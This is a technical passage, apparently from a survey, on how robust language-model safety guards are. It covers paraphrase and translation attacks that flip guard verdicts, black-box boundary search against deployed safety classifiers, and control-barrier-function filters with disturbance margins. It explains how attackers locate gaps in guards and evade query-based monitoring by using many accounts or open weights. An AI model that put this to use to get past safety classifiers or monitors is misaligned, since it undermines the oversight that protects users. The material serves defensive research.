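High accuracy is therefore weak evidence of robustness. In a toy example in the same paper, the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates every ε. A perfect classifier has a natural error of zero, but every input is within ε of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that gives every input the same label has a natural error of 50% and no boundary error, so its robust error is 50%. To balance accuracy and robustness, TRADES adds a training term that pushes the boundary away from the data. It raised accuracy under white-box attack to about 57%, compared with at most 47% for a group of earlier defences.

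*Robust optimization for adversarial learning with finite sample complexity guarantees* (2024) connects the split to L. An input within ε of the boundary has a clearance of at most L·ε, so all the boundary error comes from inputs with small clearance. Zhang and colleagues assume that inputs come from a fixed distribution, but the texts a decoding-time guard judges depend partly on its own earlier interventions. A filter that lets texts end up just above zero can increase the boundary error without making more mistakes on unaltered prompts.

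### Language fits the picture only partly

An image can change by a tiny amount in every pixel, but the smallest change to a text is one character or one token. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) notes that the usual definition of L therefore doesn't apply directly to text. The standard measure of distance for text is instead the Levenshtein distance, the fewest character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another.

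Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, built text classifiers around this measure. A classifier's answer is guaranteed not to change under up to h/L edits, rounded down to a whole number. With L = 1, a clearance h of 2.3 protects against any two edits, while a clearance of 0.9 protects against none. On a benchmark of news articles, they could certify a correct answer for 38.8% of texts against one edit and 13.9% against two. Two edits amount to about one typo. The classifiers were also small convolutional networks, much simpler than the language models that most current guards use.

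For those larger models, L is usually unknown or useless. Self-attention, which a transformer uses to relate the tokens of a text to each other, has no finite L over all possible inputs. If the inputs stay within a fixed range, a bound exists, but it grows with the square root of the text's length (*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, 2025). In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained language models to have a known bound. One with a bound below 10 predicted the next token correctly 21% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model, they had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴. At a clearance of 0.3, h/L would then guarantee safety only against changes smaller than about 10⁻²⁶⁵. The model's actual behaviour was far from this worst case, so the figure reflects the method of calculating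 bounds more than the model's fragility.

Without a usable L, the remaining option is to change the wording and see how much the score moves. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, paraphrased responses and passed them to six open guard models. In one example, two polite refusals got safety scores of 0.98 and 0.41. With a threshold of 0.5, that is a clearance of 0.48 for one and −0.09 for the other. They then counted how often at least one paraphrase of a response changed the verdict:

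| Safety score of the original response | Responses with a changed verdict, range over six guards |
|---|---|
| 0.75 to 1 (confidently safe) | 0.06–0.8% |
| Between 0.25 and 0.75 (ambiguous) | 24–83% |
| 0 to 0.25 (confidently unsafe) | 36–75% |

The first two rows fit what h/L would predict, with many flips near the threshold and few far from it. The third row doesn't fit, because rewording moved many responses to the safe side even though they started far on the unsafe side. This is also the direction an attacker wants. Several of the rates are round numbers such as 50, 60 and 75%, so the band may have held few responses, and the exact figures deserve little weight.

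Pinneri and Louizos also trained the guards to give all paraphrases of a response a similar score. For the larger Llama Guard model, this cut the average flip rate from 45% to 25%. The improvement carried over only partly to styles not included in the training, such as legalese and pirate talk. On those styles, the same guard flipped less often on unsafe and ambiguous responses, but its flip rate on confidently safe ones rose from 6.5% to 10%.

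More recent results are less alarming. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, tested 19 guards that decide whether an AI agent's next action is safe. They changed only the user's request, not the agent's actions, which separates the effect on the guard's score from any effect on the model's behaviour. As a baseline, they measured how many verdicts changed after a meaningless edit to the spacing. Rewording the request in English changed at most 1.4 percentage points more verdicts than this baseline for any general-purpose model, but up to 3.5 points more for guards built for the task.

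Translating the request had a larger effect. For the nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, the average shift rose from 1.5 points for French to 4.4 for Amharic. Some individual shifts were much larger. When one request was translated into Turkish, a guard went from blocking 12% of the steps to blocking 92%. The largest models' verdicts barely changed. The steadiest of these models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave the same verdicts when it didn't receive the request at all, so its stability comes from ignoring the request.

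The two studies are compatible. Pinneri and Louizos reworded the text being judged and counted a flip if any paraphrase in a set changed the verdict, which is closer to what an attacker with many attempts would achieve. Demirkiran and Ernstberger reworded the context and counted each verdict separately. Neither team searched for the most damaging wording, so both sets of figures are probably lower than what a determined attacker could reach.

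A guard can therefore give nearly the same score to texts with very different meanings, and very different scores to texts that mean the same thing. An attack is easier when a text's score is close to the boundary, but some attacks work even when it isn't. A wider margin would help little against the refusal phrases that Feng and colleagues tested, and not at all against a request sent to the model as an image when the guard reads only text.

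### What it costs to find the boundary

An attacker who doesn't know the score can still learn where the boundary is by trial and error. Suppose that the input were a single number between 0 and 1, and that the guard blocked everything above some unknown value. Each query at the midpoint of the remaining interval halves it, so narrowing the interval to a width w takes about

log₂(1/w)

queries. A precision of one thousandth takes 10 queries, and a precision of one millionth takes only 20. Extra precision is cheap.

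Mapping the boundary takes more queries when the input has more dimensions. If the input consists of d numbers and the boundary is flat, the attacker needs d points to determine it, and finding them to precision w takes about d·log₂(1/w) queries. With 1,000 dimensions and a precision of one thousandth, that is about 10,000 queries. A curved boundary takes far more, because the number of patches to examine grows like (1/w)^(d−1), which is a billion even with 10 dimensions and a precision of one tenth. But an attacker needs only one usable gap, so mapping the whole boundary is unnecessary.

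Randomness also increases the number of tries an attacker needs. If the guard judges the response and the model words it differently each time, the same prompt may be blocked on one try and allowed on the next. Telling a block rate of 50% from one of 55% takes about 400 tries. There is also no obvious midpoint between two text prompts, so these formulas show how the number of tries grows but can't be used to predict it for a real guard.

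*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, February 2026) showed that attackers can defeat deployed safety classifiers by learning only whether each query was blocked or allowed.

A query limit works against any search of this kind because it caps how much an attacker can learn. Monitoring across requests works because searching near a boundary produces many blocks. In the one-dimensional example, a search with 10,000 queries would produce about 5,000 blocks, since about half of all queries would be blocked. The same number of ordinary requests would produce about five, at the 0.05% rate that Cunningham and colleagues report. Davies and colleagues also recommend this kind of monitoring. They used accounts that were exempt from bans, and they expect that repeated flags would probably have got an ordinary account banned.

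An attacker can spread the queries over many accounts, so the monitoring has to link requests across accounts. Neither defence protects a guard whose weights are public, because an attacker can run it privately and query it without limit.

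## What robust and input-to-state safety guarantee under disturbance

The proof behind a safety filter assumes that the system responds exactly as modeled. In practice, a truck's brakes act late, a robot's motors deliver less force than the controller commanded, and a language model may respond to a guard's correction more weakly than predicted. Control theory treats any such difference as a disturbance d of size at most δ. A designer can tighten the filter until even the worst disturbance can't push the system out of the safe set, or let the system leave the set by a limited amount. Engineers developed both approaches for vehicles and robots, where nobody is trying to make the disturbance worse.

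### From the safe set to a slightly larger one

Outside the safe set, the plain CBF condition requires the score to rise, so a system that a disturbance has pushed out tends to come back. Xu and colleagues drew two results from this in their 2015 paper on cruise control. If the disturbance shrinks to nothing as the state approaches the boundary, the system stays in the safe set. If the disturbance doesn't shrink but is small enough, the system stays in a somewhat larger set or returns to it. An attack on a text guard belongs to the second case, because the effect of an altered prompt doesn't weaken as the text nears the boundary.

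This result shows that a larger set exists but not how large it is. Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, noted that engineers usually just left some buffer and had no method for estimating how much they needed. They called a system input-to-state safe (ISSf) if, under every disturbance of size at most δ, it never leaves the enlarged set

h ≥ −γ(δ)

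once it is inside. Here γ is a function that is zero at δ = 0 and grows with δ. Without a disturbance, the enlarged set is the safe set itself, and a small disturbance allows only a small violation.

A plain filter may have no such limit. Kolathaya and Ames give the example

dx/dt = −x + x²·(u + d)

with x ≤ 2 as the safe set. Doing nothing (u = 0) is safe without a disturbance, because x shrinks towards zero by itself. But if x starts at 2 and d = 1, x grows at a rate of 2 and never stops growing. The disturbance has more effect the larger x is. So does the control, and the remedy is a correction that grows in the same way. With u = −x², x can't exceed 2 + δ²/4, which is 2.25 for δ = 1.

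The name "input-to-state safety" is adapted from "input-to-state stability", an older term for systems that stay near a resting point when disturbed. Krstic (2021), in *Inverse Optimal Safety Filters*, objects to the name because control engineers normally use "input" for the action that the controller chooses, and here it means the disturbance. He prefers "disturbance-to-state safety", and traces the property itself back to controllers from 2006. The usual name is also misleading for language models, because readers will take "input" to mean the prompt, but the disturbance can equally be a correction that only partly works. The name is still used, for instance in *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026).

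An ISSf guarantee can also be empty. Kolathaya and Ames point out that a large disturbance makes the enlarged set large, so a system may satisfy the definition while far into the unsafe zone. This happens quickly with text scores. If the score h is a threshold of 0.5 minus the probability of harm, it can never be lower than −0.5, so a guarantee of h ≥ −0.5 excludes nothing.

### Tightening the condition or limiting the violation

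Suppose that the disturbance adds to the action, so that the score changes at the rate

dh/dt = a + b·(u + d)

Engineers call the size of b, ‖b‖, the control authority. The disturbance acts through the same b, so it can lower the rate by at most ‖b‖·δ.

Robust tightening adds exactly this amount to the condition:

a + b·u ≥ −α·h + ‖b‖·δ

For any disturbance up to δ, dh/dt is then at least −α·h, and the original safe set stays safe. The filter needs the value of δ, and its guarantee holds only if the disturbance never exceeds that value. Singh and colleagues use this tightening in their text filter.

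The ISSf design adds a different term:

a + b·u ≥ −α·h + ‖b‖²/ε

The designer chooses the constant ε, and a smaller ε makes the filter stricter. (Kolathaya and Ames multiply by ε where later papers divide by it, so in their paper a larger ε is stricter.) To find the guarantee, subtract the worst effect of the disturbance from the added term and complete the square:

‖b‖²/ε − ‖b‖·δ = (‖b‖/√ε − √ε·δ/2)² − ε·δ²/4

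A square is never negative, so the rate is at least −α·h − ε·δ²/4. The score therefore can't fall below

h = −ε·δ²/(4α)

The disturbance bound δ appears in this result but not in the filter, so a designer can build the filter without knowing δ and work out the possible violation for any δ afterwards.

The simplest example has a single number x as its state, with dx/dt = u + d and h = x, so a = 0 and b = 1. Let α = 1, δ = 0.2 and ε = 5, and suppose the nominal action always pushes hard enough towards the boundary to keep the filter active.

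- With the plain filter, u ≥ −x, the worst disturbance gives dx/dt = −x − 0.2. Starting from 1, x crosses zero after about 1.8 seconds and tends to −0.2, which is −δ/α.
- With the ISSf filter, u ≥ −x + 0.2, the formula guarantees x ≥ −0.05. The result is better than that, because the worst disturbance exactly cancels the added 0.2 and x tends to zero.
- If nothing disturbs the ISSf filter, the added 0.2 remains, and x stops at 0.2. This standing clearance, 1/(ε·α), is the price of the protection.

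Robust tightening adds ‖b‖·δ, which is also 0.2, so in this example it gives the same filter. Adding a margin also gives the same filter. Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2021) note in *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* that a designer can shrink the set the filter defends so that it still fits inside the original set after the disturbance enlarges it. The plain filter lets x fall 0.2 below its limit, so the limit must rise by m = 0.2. The condition becomes u ≥ −(x − 0.2), which is the same inequality.

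The three methods differ here only in what the designer has to know and what the theorem covers. If the real disturbance is 0.4, all three let x fall to −0.2. The ISSf formula still applies and gives exactly this value, but the guarantees from the tightening and the margin no longer apply because they assumed a disturbance of 0.2.

The filters differ when b is not 1. In the next table, only the control authority changes, and α, δ and ε stay the same.

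| Control authority ‖b‖ | Largest loss from the disturbance | Added by robust tightening | Added by ISSf | Lowest score with ISSf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The ISSf term is too small where the correction is weak, and the score falls to its guaranteed limit. The term is larger than necessary where the correction is strong, which keeps the system well away from the boundary. Robust tightening matches the disturbance at every value of b if δ is correct.

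Krstic also proposes doubling the filter's correction, which doesn't require δ. His reason is that the standard filter makes the best choice only for the current moment, while the doubled one is optimal over the whole run for an objective that rewards both safety and closeness to the nominal action. Doubling also leaves clearance. In the example above with a nominal action of −1, x comes to rest at 0.5 without a disturbance and at 0.4 with one. The clearance shrinks as the nominal action gets weaker. At −0.1 it is only 0.05, and a disturbance of 0.2 then takes x to −0.05, so doubling protects least against a slow drift.

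### A term that fades with distance

A constant ε makes the filter equally strict everywhere, even where the boundary is far away. Alan and colleagues therefore let ε grow with the score, for example as

ε(h) = ε₀·e^(λh)

The filter is strict near the boundary, where ε is small. Far inside the safe set, ε is large and the added term almost disappears. The proof requires only that ε satisfy a smoothness condition and never decrease as h rises.

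With ε₀ = 5 and λ = 5, the one-dimensional filter still adds 0.2 at the boundary, so x still tends to zero under the worst disturbance. Without a disturbance, x stops at about 0.11 instead of 0.2, so the tunable version gives the same protection at the boundary with a little over half the standing clearance.

Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2022) tested the method on a heavy truck in *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles*. The truck was meant to follow 25 metres behind a car until the car braked hard. They used a recording of the car's motion so that every run was the same. The score was the following distance in metres minus the distance required at the current speeds. The plain filter kept the score above zero in simulation but consistently failed on the road, because the truck reached the commanded braking after a delay. Commanded and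 actual acceleration differed by up to about 4 metres per second squared, so they set δ to 4.5 and added the ISSf term. The table shows six of the nine settings they tried, each in three runs.

| ε₀ | λ | Guaranteed lowest score (m) | Lowest score observed (m) | Extra following distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | −40.5 | 22.1 | 25.4 |
| 4 | 0 | −202.5 | 1.0 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 0 | −253.1 | −0.5 | 3.5 |
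| 0.8 | 0.25 | −7.0 | 0.8 | 4.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | −4.4 | 0.4 | 4.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.8 | −1.3 | 2.2 |

With a constant ε (λ = 0), the truck had to double its following distance to get a guarantee of −40.5 metres, which is still meaningless. The tunable version brought the guarantee down to a few metres with about 4 metres of extra distance. Even that is weaker than it looks, because the required distance at a standstill is only 2 metres, so a score of −3.8 would mean the truck had hit the car.

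The guarantee also didn't predict which settings would work. The setting with the strongest guarantee in the table broke the safety requirement, while a setting with a guarantee of −202.5 metres met it. Alan and colleagues used the theory to decide which term to add and how to tune it, but they found good settings by testing them. A formal guarantee for a text guard therefore can't replace measurements under attack, even when the formula behind it is correct.

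### The margin for a token filter

For tokens, the disturbance is an unexpected loss of up to w at each step, so the condition that actually holds is

h(next) ≥ r·h(now) − w

After one token the score is at least r·h(0) − w, after two it is at least r²·h(0) − r·w − w, and after k tokens it is at least

h(k) ≥ r^k·h(0) − w·(1 + r + … + r^(k−1))

The first term shrinks to nothing, and the sum in brackets tends to 1/(1 − r). The worst-case floor is therefore

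−w/(1 − r)

Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024) prove this bound in *Bounding Stochastic Safety* as the discrete-time form of input-to-state safety (ISSf), writing α for the retention factor and δ for the loss. The bound matches the continuous-time floor −δ/α, where α is instead 1 − r for tokens.

A margin of the same size restores safety:

m = w/(1 − r)

With w = 0.02 and r = 0.8, the floor is −0.10 and the margin is 0.10. The filter applies its condition to h − m instead of h, so it requires h(next) ≥ r·h(now) + 0.02. The extra 0.02 cancels the loss at each step, so the text can start at any score of zero or above, even below the full margin, as long as the filter can find tokens that raise the score when the condition requires it.

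Under the formula, a high r needs a larger margin, even though it makes the text keep most of its clearance at each step. The next table assumes a loss of 0.02 per token. Its last column is for a filter without a margin and a text that starts at 0.5.

| Retention factor r | Margin needed | First token at which the score can be below zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 9 |
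| 0.9 | 0.20 | 12 |
| 0.95 | 0.40 | 16 |
| 0.99 | 2.00 | 23 |

A high r delays the crossing but allows a deeper fall afterwards. Below zero, the same condition controls how fast the score has to recover. At a score of −0.1 and r = 0.8, the next text has to reach only −0.08, and a loss of 0.02 returns it to −0.1. At r = 0.5 it would have to reach −0.05, so the same loss would leave it at −0.07. The floor is the score at which the required recovery equals the loss, so a slower recovery lowers it. At r = 0.99 the margin would be 2, which is impossible for a score that can't exceed 1, such as Miyaoka and Inoue's.

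A designer can use a different r on each side of the limit, because the general CBF condition allows any increasing function of the score. For example, a filter could keep 80% of the clearance at each token while the score is above the limit, and require the next token to bring the score back to the limit whenever it falls below. The score then falls below the limit by at most a single loss, so a margin of 0.02 is enough instead of 0.10. This works only if some token can restore the score at once, which is a strong assumption once the text is already unsafe.

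What counts as a loss depends on the guard. CBF-LLM scores each candidate text directly, so its w is zero. For a guard that steers hidden states, w is the most it can overestimate the next score. Cosner and colleagues add the case where no action meets the condition. The filter can then relax the condition, and the ISSf framework covers the effect. If the best available token misses the condition by 0.05, w is at least 0.05, and at r = 0.8 the margin grows to 0.25.

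An error in reading the score is different, because it doesn't accumulate when the guard scores the whole text afresh at each step. With no other loss, the true score can fall only to −η, however long the text is. Treating the same error as a loss at every token would give w = (1 + r)·η. With η = 0.02 and r = 0.8, that would mean a floor of −0.18 instead of −0.02. The full margin for a guard with both problems is

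m = η + w/(1 − r)

### Which assumptions hold for text

The continuous theory uses the score's gradient, so the score must be smooth. *BarrierSteer* assumes one that is continuously differentiable over the model's hidden states. Singh and colleagues need two derivatives, because their correction acts on the first token while the score is computed from the last, so the correction affects the score only through a second rate of change. Many classifiers aren't that smooth, and some return only a verdict. The token formula, h(next) ≥ r·h(now) − w, needs no derivatives, so it is defined for any score. Smoothness is a property of the classifier, so an attacker can't remove it by changing the prompt. But a smooth score can still be very steep, and an attacker who has the weights can use the gradient to lower the score as easily as the guard uses it to raise the score.

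A second assumption is that the filter corrects the system at every instant. *BarrierSteer* corrects once per decoding step, and Singh and colleagues treat the model's depth as continuous time and leave sampling out. Unlike a car, a text has no state between two tokens, so the assumption holds in discrete form, even under attack, if the guard checks every token. Random sampling is harder to handle, because a correction to the hidden state makes harmful tokens less likely but the model may still draw one. The loss w then has to cover the worst token the model could draw. A filter that sets the probability of forbidden tokens to zero avoids this problem.

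Control authority is a more serious problem. Almubarak, Sadegh and Theodorou (2023), in *Barrier States Theory for Safety-Critical Multi-Objective Control*, criticise CBF conditions because the control has to appear in them and because a fixed rate limit may leave no feasible action. They instead track a barrier's value as an extra state of the system. Singh and colleagues assume that their correction can be as large as necessary and that it always affects the score, which has to be checked for each model's weights. In a real model, the correction can't grow without limit because the text eventually stops making sense.

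The ISSf term also relies on the disturbance acting through the same channel as the correction. This is reasonable for a truck, where the disturbance is an error in the braking itself. An altered prompt acts on the whole model, so it can have a large effect where the correction has almost none. If b = 0.1 and ε = 5 in the earlier example, but the disturbance lowers the score directly by 0.2 per second, the ISSf term adds only 0.002 and the score falls to about −0.2, almost as far as with no protection. Krstic's version gives the disturbance its own channel, but it then requires that the system's own behaviour withstand the disturbance wherever the control has no effect on the score. A model that a jailbreak has pushed towards harmful text is unlikely to meet that condition.

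Text guards can end the response, an action with no equivalent on the road. Stopping leaves the text and its score unchanged, so it always satisfies the condition if the score is still at or above the guard's limit. A guard that can stop therefore keeps enough authority against an attacker as long as it acts before the score falls below the limit. A guard that only steers lacks this fallback. Once the score is below the limit, stopping prevents further harm but can't restore the score or take back what the user has already read.

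A deliberate attacker does the most damage to the assumption that the disturbance has a known bound. Alan and colleagues could measure δ on the truck because no one was choosing the conditions in which its brakes perform worst. Measuring w on ordinary prompts gives the largest loss those prompts cause, and an attacker looks for a prompt that causes a larger one. Better estimates from data don't solve this. Kim and Sloth (2025), in *Robust Adaptive Time-Varying Control Barrier Function with Application to Robotic Surface Treatment*, make a polishing robot's filter less cautious by narrowing the range of its unknown parameters as measurements come in. Those parameters are constant, so past measurements limit their future values, but past prompts don't limit what an attacker sends next.

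ISSf handles this better than robust tightening because the filter doesn't use δ and the formula holds for whatever disturbance the attacker achieves. But the violation it allows grows with the square of the disturbance. With α = 1 and ε = 5, the guaranteed floor is −0.05 for δ = 0.2, −0.2 for δ = 0.4 and −0.8 for δ = 0.8. If the score can't go below −0.5, the guarantee rules nothing out once δ reaches about 0.63, and an operator who doesn't know δ can't tell whether it has reached that point.

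Cosner and colleagues find worst-case bounds too cautious for most engineering, because they protect against "adversarial disturbances which are uncommon in practice". They instead calculate the probability of a violation over a limited number of steps, which is also the natural way to treat random failures over long outputs. In one of their simulations, the state keeps 99% of its value at each step and receives a random disturbance between −1 and 1, with mean zero and a standard deviation of at most a third. Under these random disturbances, the state typically stays within a few units of zero, but the worst-case lower bound is −100. An opponent who chose −1 every time would take the state from zero to about −98 in 400 steps.

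A guard under attack is closer to the second situation, although an attacker who writes one prompt can't choose the disturbance at every token. Krstic models the conflict as a game in which the disturbance is chosen to reduce safety with as little energy as possible. A real attacker is limited by queries and computing time instead, and none of these theorems translates those limits into a value of δ.

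## A filter that keeps a fixed distance from the boundary

A guard can enforce a margin by applying the plain safety condition to h − m rather than h. Singh and colleagues instead used a penalty that becomes infinite as the clearance falls to m. They added it to an earlier filter that had no margin. *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* (Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada, 2025) had proposed that filter to prevent toxic text. It steers a language model by changing only its first token.

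### Steering a model through its first token

A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and revises these vectors in a series of layers. In each layer, attention mixes information from other tokens into each vector, and a feedforward network then transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the model uses the last token's vector to predict the next token. Silvestre and colleagues treat depth as time, so t measures how far the vectors have progressed through the layers within one prediction, not how many tokens the model has generated. If each layer changes the vectors only a little, the layers approximate continuous movement.

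They put an extra token in front of the prompt and let a controller choose its velocity u as it passes through the layers. This resembles prefixing, which adds a fixed piece of text to a prompt to steer the model away from toxic output, except that the prefix is a single token that keeps changing. The score is

h = γ − toxicity

where γ is the highest toxicity allowed. A classifier rates the sentence that would result if the model predicted the next token from the last token's current vector. Silvestre and colleagues don't design the controller itself, and they report no experiment.

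The controller's action u affects the score only indirectly. It sets the velocity of the first token, whose position affects the velocity of the last token through attention. The position of the last token determines the score. So dh/dt depends on the first token's position but not on u, which appears only in the second derivative, d²h/dt².

Control engineers say that such a score has relative degree two. Xiao and Belta (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree*, define the term as the number of times one has to differentiate the score before the control appears. Their example is a car that must keep a fixed distance from the car ahead. The pedals set the acceleration, which is the second derivative of the gap. (The cruise-control score described earlier subtracts a multiple of the speed, so braking already appears in its first derivative.)

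The remedy is to control a second quantity that includes the score's rate of change:

h₁ = dh/dt + α·h

The plain safety condition holds as long as h₁ ≥ 0. The control does appear in the derivative of h₁, so the filter requires dh₁/dt ≥ −α₁·h₁, where α₁ is a second rate that the designer chooses. If h and h₁ both start at zero or above, both stay there. Xiao and Belta note that some starting states can't meet this condition. If h starts at zero and is falling, h₁ is negative for every choice of α.

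### What "almost every parameter" establishes

The filter works only if u has some influence on dh₁/dt. This control authority is the product of the slope of the score at the last token and the effect of a small movement of the first token on the last token's velocity. Silvestre and colleagues argue that, for any given state and depth, movements of the first token can change that velocity in every direction for almost every choice of the model's attention parameters. "Almost every" here means that the exceptions have zero volume, just as a line has zero area in a plane.

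The proof uses a determinant that depends analytically on the parameters. Such a function is zero either everywhere or only on a set of zero volume, so a single example with a nonzero determinant shows that it is nonzero everywhere outside such a set.

The result is weaker than it sounds because it applies to one state at a time. Even if almost every model has control authority at any particular state, every model could still lose it at some state. Similarly, for any number x, almost every number p differs from x, yet every p equals some x. Singh and colleagues point this out and require the operator to check the model's actual weights over the whole region that the text will pass through. Their guarantee ends if the text leaves that region.

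There is also a geometric reason why authority has to vanish somewhere, whatever the parameters are. Normalisation keeps each token's vector on a closed surface, a kind of stretched sphere, so the first token's push on the score has a maximum when the other tokens are fixed. At that maximum, a small movement of the vector has almost no effect on the push, just as a small step at the top of a hill barely changes one's height.

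Two tokens on a circle make it concrete. With one attention head, even attention, the simplest parameters and no feedforward network, the first token turns the second at a rate of

sin(θ)/(2√2)

where θ is the angle between them. The rate peaks at about 0.35 when θ is 90 degrees, and at that point the control authority, which is proportional to cos(θ), is zero. The check that Singh and colleagues recommend is to confirm that the determinant isn't zero. Here the determinant is 1/8 at every angle, so the check would miss the problem.

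An unlimited u therefore lets the controller move the first token at any speed, but it can't raise the push above 0.35. No correction is large enough if the rest of the prompt pulls the last token towards harm more strongly than that, and an attacker who controls the prompt sets the strength of that pull.

Authority can also be small without being zero. In the proof's example, the first token's influence is inversely proportional to the number of tokens, so a prompt ten times as long leaves a tenth of the influence. But trained models don't spread their attention evenly. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that almost 80% of the attention in Llama 405B goes to the first token on a typical prompt. In a Gemma 7B attention head that they examined, though, the first token had the smallest value vector, which is what attention passes on, so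 attending to it changed little. They argue that models use the first token partly to avoid mixing too much information between the other tokens.

Real models do respond when the first token carries useful information. In *BOS Summary*, Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) let the first token gather information from the whole prompt at a single layer, which a transformer normally prevents. This raised the average accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model that reads images and text from 77.3% to 78.6% on four benchmarks. They measured accuracy, not safety, so the result shows that information in the first token can affect the output, but not that the effect is strong enough to hold back a harmful answer.

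### A penalty that becomes infinite at the margin

The filter of Silvestre and colleagues protects only h ≥ 0. Singh and colleagues add the margin with a barrier Lyapunov function, a penalty V that is finite inside the permitted region and infinite at its edge. If the penalty starts at a finite value and never rises, the system can't reach the edge. Rayabagi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) report in *On unified asymmetric barrier Lyapunov functions* that an early logarithmic version put a hard limit on velocity in a control problem motivated by a simplified aircraft model.

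For text, Singh and colleagues use

V(h) = ln(h/(h − m))

which grows without limit as h falls towards m.

In their 2019 survey, Ames and colleagues call this approach "overly strong and conservative", because a penalty that may never rise means a score that may never fall. Singh and colleagues soften the requirement with a target clearance h_c above the margin:

dV/dt ≤ −β·(V(h) − V(h_c))

When the score is below the target, the penalty has to shrink at a rate set by β, so the score has to rise. Above the target, the penalty may grow, so the text may lose some clearance. Without a target, the penalty would also have to keep shrinking forever, which no filter could achieve because the score can't exceed γ.

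Since V falls as h rises, the condition is equivalent to a minimum rate of change for the score:

dh/dt ≥ v(h), where v(h) = β·(V(h) − V(h_c))/|V′(h)|

and V′ is the slope of the penalty. With the settings that Singh and colleagues simulated (m = 0.1, h_c = 0.3 and β = 2), the calculation at h = 0.2 is as follows. The penalty is ln 2, or 0.693, and at the target it is ln 1.5, or 0.405. The slope has size m/(h·(h − m)) = 5. The required rate is therefore 2 × 0.288/5, or about 0.115 per unit of depth. The next table gives other points, with the plain condition at α = 1 for comparison.

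| Clearance h | Penalty V | Lowest rate allowed with the penalty | Lowest rate allowed by the plain condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 2.40 | 0.044 | −0.11 |
| 0.15 | 1.10 | 0.104 | −0.15 |
| 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.115 | −0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.079 | −0.25 |
| 0.30 | 0.41 | 0 | −0.30 |
| 0.40 | 0.29 | −0.283 | −0.40 |

Between the margin and the target, the score has to keep rising, whereas the plain condition would let it fall. The required rate of increase peaks at about 0.117, near h = 0.19, and then drops towards zero at the margin, even though the penalty is infinite there. This is because the slope of the penalty grows faster than the penalty itself, so a tiny rise in the score reduces the penalty quickly.

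Most of the required recovery comes from the target, not the margin. If the margin is zero and the target stays at 0.3, the required rate at h = 0.2 is still 0.133.

The control doesn't appear in dh/dt, so the filter has to work one derivative higher, as before. Let E = dh/dt − v(h) be the amount by which the score's rate exceeds the minimum. The filter requires

dE/dt ≥ −c·E

with a constant c, which was 1 in the simulation. If E starts at zero or above, it stays there, and the score always changes at least as fast as v(h) demands. Written out, the constraint is

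d²h/dt² ≥ v′(h)·dh/dt − c·E

where v′ is the slope of v. Its left-hand side is linear in u, so the filter can find the smallest sufficient correction with the same closed formula as an ordinary safety filter. In this model the margin adds only a few operations per step to the cost of the filter that Silvestre and colleagues proposed.

### The clearance floor and its conditions

Singh and colleagues prove that, without disturbances,

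h(t) ≥ min(h(0), h_c)

A text that starts at 0.2 never falls below 0.2, and one that starts at 0.45 never falls below 0.3. This guarantee requires a starting clearance larger than m and a starting rate of at least v(h), so a text that starts at 0.2 must already be improving at 0.115. It does not cover prompts that start too close to the margin, or below the target without improving fast enough.

These conditions must hold for every token, because the model appends each new token to the text and starts again at the first layer. There, the classifier rates the word that the model would predict from a vector that no layer has processed yet. That word may have little to do with the one the model eventually produces, so even a harmless prompt could plausibly fail the test.

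As with any guard, the margin must also exceed the score error η, which here must include both the classifier's own error and the error of the smooth substitute that Singh and colleagues use when the classifier isn't smooth enough.

For disturbances, they calculate a budget: the largest δ for which the filter still guarantees a floor above the margin without any tightening. With c = 1 it is

δ* = (largest value of v between m and h_c)/L

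where L is the largest control authority in the region. The disturbance acts through the same channel as the correction, so a larger L lets it do more damage. If L were 1, the budget would be about 0.117. The guaranteed floor would then fall from 0.30 without a disturbance to 0.27 at δ = 0.05, 0.23 at δ = 0.1 and 0.19 at the budget. Beyond the budget there is no guaranteed floor at all, because the disturbance can outweigh the required recovery everywhere between the margin and the target.

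A plain filter with its limit raised to 0.3 would weaken more gradually than the barrier filter. Its condition is dh/dt ≥ −α·(h − 0.3), which gives the same floor, min(h(0), 0.3), without a disturbance. With α = 1.15, both filters require the same rate at h = 0.2, but the plain filter requires faster recovery as the clearance shrinks. At h = 0.11, it requires a rate of 0.22, compared with 0.044 for the barrier filter. A disturbance that lowers the score's rate by 0.2 would reduce the plain filter's floor to about 0.13 and leave the barrier filter with no floor.

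The moved limit also works below 0.1, where the logarithmic penalty is undefined and can't guide recovery. Ames and colleagues make a similar point about barriers that become infinite at the boundary, and generally prefer a score that is defined on both sides. But the penalty allows more freedom above the target. At h = 0.4, it lets the score fall at a rate of 0.28, compared with 0.115 for the moved limit.

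### What the simulation measured

Singh and colleagues tested the filter on a very small transformer that had one attention head and two tokens and generated no words. Each token was a point on a circle. Toxicity was 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the second token and a fixed safe direction. γ was 0.5, so the boundary lies 60 degrees from the safe direction. The margin lies at about 53 degrees and the target at about 37 degrees.

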